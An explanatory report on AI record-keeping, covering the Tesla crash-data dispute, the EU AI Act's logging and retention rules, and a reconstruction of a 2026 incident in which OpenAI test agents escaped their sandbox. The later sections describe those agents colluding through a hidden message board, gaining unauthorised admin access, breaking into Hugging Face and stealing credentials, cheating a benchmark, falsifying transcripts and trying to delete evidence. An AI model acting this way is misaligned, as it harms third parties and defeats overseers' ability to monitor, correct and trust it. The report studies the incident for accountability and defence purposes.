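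Tesla had a financial interest in the case and controlled the servers, the index and the search. When it reported that it had found nothing, neither the plaintiffs nor the magistrate judge could tell whether the search had been careful and honest. Laws can require companies to keep records, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but outsiders also need a way to find out that a particular record exists. In this case the evidence came from a deleted file on a damaged computer, which had survived five years in police storage and at least one risky attempt to read it.

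According to Electrek, the plaintiffs' experts also found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents). With this information they could ask for the specific file and check that it matched the one the car had sent. If the car had also sent these details to an independent body on the night of the crash, Riso could have requested the snapshot by name in 2019. The body would not have needed to hold any video or personal data.

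Exclusive control of the data also hurt Tesla. Smith called the snapshot "amazingly helpful", yet Tesla went without it for most of the lawsuit and then had to explain to a jury why it had said the data wasn't there. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing in part that talk of a cover-up had inflamed the jury.

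Future plaintiffs may not be able to recover a second copy of the crash data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to this data, and that he could not extract it today from a car that crashed in the same way.

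## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged and kept

No law specified what Tesla had to include in the snapshot from McGee's car or how long to keep it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets such rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Companies must declare how accurate these systems are, build in automatic logging, keep the logs and report serious incidents. Authorities may inspect the records. Unlike the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, the Act carries fines. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

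### Who has duties, and from when

The Act places most duties on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a European hospital bought Epic's sepsis alarm, Epic would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives both definitions in full.

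A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include remote biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product must be assessed by an outside body. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is on neither list, so it becomes high-risk only when someone supplies or adapts it for a listed use.

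The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the rules on monitoring after sale and incident reports kept their date of 2 August 2026. But these rules concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates, so for now they have little to apply to.

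Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the start date, later units of the same model do not have to comply until the design changes significantly. A private clinic could buy a sepsis alarm in 2031 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs if the first unit went on sale in July 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

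Cars, trains and aircraft are also listed in Annex I, but in a separate part to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and those articles do not require logging. The Act would therefore not have given the family of Naibel Benavides Leon a log of the crash. The European Union intends to add similar requirements to the laws on those products. The July amendment also moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add matching rules to the machinery law, including rules on keeping logs, by August 2028. For medical devices and other products in the main part of Annex I, the Commission may lift individual duties of the provider where the product's own law protects people equally well. The Act does not cover tests done before a system goes on sale, unless they take place in real-world conditions.

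### Accuracy that the provider has to declare

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

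The Act sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. Suppose cameras in an airport's passport hall compare 40,000 travellers a day with a watchlist and wrongly match 1 in 10,000 of them, which makes 28 false matches a week. If one person on the list arrives each week and the cameras match her correctly, only 1 match in 29 is correct. The provider could still truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.99%. Epic could likewise have declared only its AUC. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may narrow this freedom over time.

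Even a poorly chosen figure is of some use once the provider has declared it. An authority that obtains the logs can compare the system's performance in use with the written claim, and the provider cannot later switch to a more favourable metric.

### Events that the system has to log

Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

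- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation

For most systems the Act doesn't specify which events to log, so the provider works out which ones those purposes require. Read literally, Article 12 only requires providers to build a logging function. Other articles put pressure on deployers to leave it switched on, by requiring them to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it generates.

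Remote biometric identification is the exception, with a minimum list of its own. The term covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must include:

- the date and time at which each use of the system started and ended
- the database against which the system checked the input
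- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The list covers a camera that searches a watchlist for a traveller's face, but not a passport gate that compares her face with her passport photo, because the gate only checks that she is who she claims to be.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, can change the period (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers in almost the same words (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). If the airport's system stores its logs on the border police's own servers, the police have to keep them, but if it sends them to the manufacturer's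 cloud, the manufacturer probably has to. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs under financial law.

A retention policy alone is not enough to meet this duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have one but often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Riso's experience with Tesla shows how much being able to retrieve a record can matter.

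Providers must keep technical documentation much longer than logs. Article 18 requires them to keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The file describes the system's design, data, metrics and testing procedures, and includes the test logs and signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. An investigator in the eighth year can therefore still examine the pre-market test results, but the logs of the system's early use may have been deleted more than seven years before.

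### Monitoring, incidents and inspections

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plan, but under the July amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers depend on deployers for much of this data. The duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, so a manufacturer of police cameras may know less about its false matches than a medical software company such as Epic could learn about its errors from a hospital.

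When a system causes a serious incident, the provider must tell the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

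The provider must then investigate. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For high-risk systems, this rule addresses the kind of danger that arose when a technician switched on McGee's Autopilot computer. The provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. However, the rule concerns changes to the system and does not expressly stop anyone from letting the old logs expire on schedule.

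Authorities have broad access to the records that providers keep. Under Article 21, a provider must answer a reasoned request with the documents that demonstrate compliance and the logs under its control. Article 74 adds full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authority needs them for its task. An authority can get source code only as a last resort, when it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the data and documents or found them insufficient.

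The Act does not entitle people harmed by an AI system to see its logs. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, affected people may complain to the authority and obtain an explanation from the deployer of an individual decision based on an Annex III system. Companies that neglect their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides to what extent to fine its own public bodies.

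### A face match at a border

Suppose the airport's system went on sale in January 2028, so no exemption applies. At 09:14 on 6 March 2028, a camera matches a traveller's face with an entry on the watchlist. Officers hold her for five hours and release her when her fingerprints do not match. She sues, and the court hears the case on 6 November, eight months after the face match.

The log must contain the period of use, the name of the watchlist, the image of the person's face and the identity of whoever verified the match. Article 14 normally forbids any action on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive the second confirmation as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, so the log may name only one officer in some countries.

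The police had to keep this log until about 6 September. By November they may have deleted it lawfully.

| Question for the court | If the log still exists | If the police deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system match her face? | Yes, the log holds the image | Only the officers' notes or memories can show it |
| Which list did it search? | The log names the list | Other police records may show it |
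| Who confirmed the match? | The log names them | Duty rosters may narrow it down |
| Whose entry did she match, and how closely? | The minimum list does not require this | No required record |
| How accurate was the system in tests? | The technical documentation shows it | The technical documentation shows it |

Even with a complete log, the court would know which officer confirmed the match but not whether that officer checked it carefully. It could compare the camera's image with the watchlist photograph only if someone had recorded which entry matched and the entry still existed. The Act requires the log to identify the database, but not to preserve its contents as of 6 March. The court would also need the similarity score and the threshold to tell whether the match passed narrowly or by a wide margin. The general purposes of Article 12 might well require logging both, since false matches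 that barely pass the threshold are an obvious sign of risk, but the provider first decides whether to log them.

The traveller's best protection is to complain quickly. If she complains to the authority in March, it can request the logs while they still exist. Her detention may also count as a serious incident if it breached her fundamental rights, and the incident report would then alert the authority. But she has to suspect that a camera was responsible, and officers don't always explain why they stop someone.

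### The two logging standards

Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is a worldwide standard for logging in AI systems. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the Act. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies voted on, sorts the events that trigger logging into three groups. In ordinary operation, the triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests. Automated monitoring adds signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, a gradual change in performance. Human oversight adds interventions by users or operators. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the log of an error must show what failed, how severe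 the failure was, and what the system did next, such as trying again or alerting a person.

The information model is an example of how to structure these records. It is in a non-binding annex, and companies can adapt it. The main text describes the usual parts of a log entry, which the airport's system might fill in as follows.

| Part of the entry | Example for the border match |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 6 March 2028, 09:14:22, with the time zone |
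| Source | Camera 4 and the version of the matching software |
| Event code | Match above the threshold |
| Data | Face image, watchlist and its version, matched entry, score and threshold |
| Severity | High, because officers may detain someone |

The officer's decision would be a separate entry. ISO/IEC's draft requires the logging functions to make related entries traceable to each other where this is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. An entry like this would contain the answers to most of the court's questions. The software version, the score and the matched entry would take a few dozen bytes.

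ISO/IEC's draft also requires the provider to justify its choice of events to log, the precision of its timestamps and any limits on storage, and to specify what happens when the log's memory is full. According to its introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". To address this, the European draft requires continual reassessment of which events to log.

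That draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A log could therefore record that an officer never reviewed a match, or that emergency brakes did not activate when they should have. The draft is less demanding on other points, such as traceability, which it defines as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. This would not show whether a match was correct, so the airport's system could pass that test on 6 March despite matching the wrong woman.

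Its definition of "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people could also weaken the minimum list for biometric systems. If the passport hall's cameras run from 05:00 to midnight, a log could record that whole day as one use, and a provider who met only the Act's minimum might not store the time of the traveller's match. A timestamp on each entry, which ISO/IEC's draft recommends, would prevent this.

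Both standards are late. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the worldwide standard had just become a final draft and that neither text was finished. DIN, the German standards body, lists the worldwide text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but its European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN sent prEN 18229-1 out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months later than scheduled, and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about six months to apply it. Following a European standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers.

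### No duty to make outputs repeatable

None of these rules requires a provider to ensure that the same input gives the same output. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy, which a system can achieve even if its individual mistakes change from day to day. The provider does not have to keep old model weights, record a random seed or run its servers in a deterministic mode. The ten-year file describes the system and need not include a working copy.

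In the border case, an expert might want to run the traveller's image through the system again. By November the manufacturer may have updated the software and the police may have changed the watchlist, so a different result would not show that the match in March was an error. Even with the old software, rounding differences on another type of chip could lower a score from 0.8001 to 0.7999, below a threshold of 0.8.

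There are good reasons not to require exact repetition from every system. Deterministic modes slow language models down, and a small provider that rents a model from another company does not have the weights to keep. A duty to record the version, settings and score would cost far less and still let an expert see how close a decision had been. Keeping each released version in working order would cost more, but requiring it seems reasonable for systems that can lead to someone's detention.

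### Whether six months is long enough

Some harms take more than six months to surface. An applicant whom a hiring system rejects unfairly may find out only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The Michigan test of Epic's alarm covered well over six months of hospital stays. A hospital that kept scores for only six months would never have had all the data for that test at once, though rules on medical records might have required it to keep them longer.

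Small deployers also have a problem with sample size. In almost six months, the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had too few sepsis cases for a precise estimate of the alarm's sensitivity. If they deleted their logs as soon as the minimum retention period ended, they would never collect enough cases for a much more precise estimate.

Logs can also be deleted before the period for enforcing the Act ends. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. It directly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include medical devices and other Annex I products. The office can order these companies to retain data, but this helps only if someone raises a suspicion before the logs are deleted.

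The main reasons to delete logs early are cost and privacy. ISO/IEC's draft acknowledges that logging is complex and expensive and can slow a system down. If a camera produces four megabits of video a second, six months of footage takes up about eight terabytes. That is a good reason not to keep all the footage, but it hardly applies to the match entries, which would take up less than one gigabyte over six months at four false matches a day and a megabyte each.

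Privacy is the better argument for deleting match entries. Almost everyone in the airport's log is there by mistake. After six months it holds about 730 false matches, and after five years it would hold about 7,300, each with a face, a date and an apparent link to a police watchlist. Thieves could steal the log, and the police could be tempted to search it for other purposes. EU data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A later section describes the same conflict on a much larger scale, over a court order to keep logs of ChatGPT conversations.

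The Act allows different log entries to be kept for different periods, since six months is a minimum and the period has to suit the system's purpose. CEN's draft would make part of this explicit by requiring the provider of a system that could cause irreversible harm to set a retention period long enough for people to identify the harm and attribute it. A five-hour detention may not count as irreversible, so the draft might not help the traveller. The border police could still adopt their own rule, keeping an entry until the deadline to sue has passed if officers acted on a match, and deleting other entries after six months.

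## Reconstructing the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from logs

The AI Act's logging rules do not cover most tests that a company runs before it sells a system. During one such test in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July, agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the benchmark. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, private code and benchmark data. For a week afterwards, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

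### The logs that Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is the main account from the victim's side. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from some of the agents' logs, which its staff retrieved while stopping the intrusion. The logs were outside the company's systems, in a code sandbox (a closed-off space for running programs) that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet. The agents had taken over this sandbox and directed the attack from it. Analysts worked out which command or test submission lay behind each action, then looked for traces of the same actions in Hugging Face's own logs from the machines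 that process datasets and from the API, the interface through which outside programs send requests.

Hugging Face's own logs were an important check on the sandbox log because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have changed what it recorded. If the sandbox log shows a request for a file, Hugging Face's log should show the request arriving and the server's response. An action that appears in both logs is well established, but one that appears only in the sandbox log may have failed, or an agent may have altered the entry.

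Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. The analysts grouped these into about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The actions from the first two days, about 28% of the total, took place before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the company's own logs could confirm little about them.

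The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs. The agents had also split up and encrypted many of their programs, and the analysts deciphered most, but not all, of them. The analysts could not tell from the logs why the agents acted as they did, because OpenAI held the transcripts with the models' reasoning.

### Reading the evidence with an AI model

Hugging Face considered it impractical to reconstruct so many actions by hand, according to extracts from its account collected in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The few actions that succeeded were scattered among thousands that failed.

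The company therefore had AI agents read the log. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the agents were used to build a timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The analysts first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company.

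A person can quickly check a deciphered program, because a wrong key normally produces gibberish. A timeline can be compared with the log entries behind it. A model's judgement that an action was only a decoy is harder to check, and a mistake could leave a stolen credential in use. Hugging Face reduced that risk by starting to replace more credentials than the evidence required.

### The alerts at OpenAI

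Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent review. OpenAI had meant to keep agents in separate runs isolated, but since May they had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, the service from which they fetched software packages. On 26 May, some agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

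On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a scan for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

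The agents overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and to other signs that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

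In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) writes that the company deleted the agents' messages in this clean-up. That is compatible with OpenAI's report if staff removed the messages from the live service but kept a copy in the preserved storage. OpenAI can date the first file agents wrote to the old service to 20 April, which suggests that its early records survived.

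OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The monitoring tool had detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI storage service.

### What OpenAI had on record and did not use

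OpenAI's most serious failures were in interpreting its records and passing them on. By 27 June its responders knew that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to move around the network. Yet OpenAI says its leaders for incident detection and response still did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

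The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because a hacking test is bound to set off alarms about hacking. Most of those alarms are unimportant, much as most of the Epic sepsis alarm's alerts were false. This one deserved more attention because the activity had spread to a service that many other runs shared. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, since agents in later runs found a new way out of a service that OpenAI had just repaired. To prevent it, staff would have had to suspend all such tests until they understood how the agents were cooperating.

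OpenAI also had the models' reasoning text, in which agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. It had software for monitoring this text but had used it mainly on internal coding work, and much less on research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert had also reached staff on 27 June without stopping anything, so a new rule may matter more than the software. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

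Other information was missing or hard to recover. Many research runs used the same Artifactory credential, so a log entry that showed only the credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI is now adding sensors to individual machines and setting a minimum level of monitoring for all its research systems, which suggests its monitoring had been uneven.

Hugging Face also had trouble passing on a warning. Its software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. But according to TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training site, the software did not raise the alert's priority or notify the on-call team. The agents had administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's machines. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder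 within minutes on any day of the week.

### How two sets of records solved the case

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed that credentials stolen from Hugging Face had been on the agents' message board, inside OpenAI's systems, since 11 July.

On 20 July, while investigating an alert from the previous day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own attacker had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

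Neither company could have proved this as well on its own. OpenAI's agents had also collected Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally published, so finding such credentials in the agents' files did not prove a break-in. Hugging Face had OpenAI's network name, but an attacker could have planted it, and Hugging Face's analysts had already found decoys. An outsider would have had much more difficulty planting freshly stolen credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Unlike the victims' lawyers in the Tesla case, Hugging Face had its own evidence from the start.

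Investigators can also use each set of records to correct the other. OpenAI dates the agents' first command on the Modal sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July and their first confirmed administrator access there to 11:34. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates a command they ran there with administrator rights to 04:01. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents sharing full instructions for entering the sandbox at 03:32.

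### How the public account changed

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described only an autonomous agent system, and OpenAI identified itself the next day.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of 27 July refers to "the agent" in the singular. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the independent review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 agents in August, while the public had previously heard of one or two. Hundreds of agents working through one sandbox can easily look like a single attacker to the victim.

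Hugging Face also corrected its own account. It clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. OpenAI's records support the figure of two and a half days, since they date the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine to 04:38 on 11 July, 2.4 days before the last action Hugging Face recovered. In an early version of the reconstruction, which skybrian quotes, Hugging Face said the five datasets the agents had opened contained solutions to the benchmark. By 3 August, when Schneier quoted the reconstruction, Hugging Face wrote only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmark's tasks and solutions.

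More evidence was found in public places. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presented over 80,000 attack programs that outside researchers had pieced together from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched its findings. It had known that the agents used such links but not about this list, which had stayed online for more than two months. Hugging Face considers the programs duplicates of ones it already had, so they may add little to its timeline. But the researchers have published the collection with sensitive details removed, so outsiders can check parts of the account without relying on either company's logs.

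### What an attack log needs

In an invented example, an agent uses a stolen key to read ten rows of a private dataset, and both companies keep a good log.

| Field | Log of the company that runs the agent | Log of the company under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 12 July, 09:50:07.2 | 12 July, 09:50:07.4 |
| Actor | Agent 12 in test run 4417 | The sandbox's network address |
| Credential | Fingerprint 9c41 | Fingerprint 9c41, the key of a dataset server |
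| Action | Requests rows 1 to 10 | Receives a request for rows 1 to 10 |
| Result | Ten rows received | Ten rows sent |

The victim's log shows what the attacker took and whose key it used, and the other log identifies the agent. An investigator can match entries in the two logs by their times and the key.

Matching log entries by time requires synchronised clocks. On 11 July, Hugging Face's attackers averaged one recovered action every 11 seconds. If the two companies' clocks had differed by a minute, an analyst could have matched an entry to an action about five places away. Both logs should also use the same time zone.

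Each agent needs its own identity, which OpenAI's shared credential could not provide. If each run has a separate credential, that credential identifies the run, and staff can cancel that credential without interrupting other runs. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs during the clean-up on 5 and 6 July.

The stolen credentials connected the two investigations, but a log that stores working keys is a target for attackers. A log can instead store a fingerprint of each key, which is a short code calculated from it. Two companies can compare fingerprints without revealing the keys if they both use the same calculation.

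Logs should record the command that the machine ran as well as the data it received, because an encrypted program may be unreadable later. When most attempts fail, it is just as important to record the result of each one. Without the results, Hugging Face could not have told which datasets the agents had opened and which they had only tried to open.

The agents had administrator rights on Artifactory, on the Modal sandbox and on at least one of Hugging Face's machines, so they could have rewritten any log stored only on those systems. According to Swarm traces, they tried to delete evidence. A safer design immediately sends each entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but does not let the sender change old ones. Its credentials need to be stored where an intruder on the main system cannot reach them. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors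 of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Separate storage protects the log entries that a machine sent before an attacker took control of it. After that, the attacker can stop the machine from sending entries, so an unexpected gap in entries should trigger an alert. The attacker can also send false entries. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. Separate storage would have preserved those false entries unchanged.

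## What outside investigators could check at OpenAI

Only OpenAI had the transcripts that could explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, it let three outsiders study them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their review on 26 August.

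Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they believed the scoring software would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

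### The terms of the review

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the review's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The review therefore left out the agents' earlier message boards and their later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

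METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they asked staff for data. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published review. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues mark the important redactions and state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

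OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and they admit that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. If the concern did bias the review, it more likely affected the wording than the counts.

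### How the second visit led to fuller data

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These transcripts held only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The dataset held slightly over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

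After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would have taken substantial extra time. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The search found the agent for only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack.

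OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15, so some of the apparent gap came from the earlier search. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back to work with a larger set.

This test was possible because the message board and the transcripts both recorded the same events. If the transcripts were complete, investigators should have been able to match almost every message to its author's transcript.

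OpenAI had found the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents whose involvement was already apparent. For the third visit, it searched both models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for any mention of the message board's location. This simpler search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The investigators ran the test again with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely author. Only one message had no identified author, so they could be 95% confident that the agents in their dataset had written at least 95% of the messages. The estimate for activity is lower because the transcripts had gaps, some of them left when the agents' machines reset and lost recent activity. The test also could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels. The investigators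 found some traffic of that kind but considered it a small minority.

The larger dataset changed the findings. The investigators could now follow the agents' projects from start to finish, and they discovered that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They also learned on this visit that some of the transcripts were not accurate records.

Even the larger set lacked timestamps for individual actions, a basic feature of a good log. Each transcript had only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds, with 99.8% of estimates within five minutes and the worst about nine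 hours off. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a further check.

### A participant in the incident reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. Its safety filters interfered with this work, as other models' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version without them.

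Sol searched the full dataset for 12 kinds of behaviour. One search was for agents that considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten results, three to six of them genuine, and none of those agents warned anyone. Sol and its sub-agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of it by hand but had to trust much of it. They also had little time to use the results of three of the searches.

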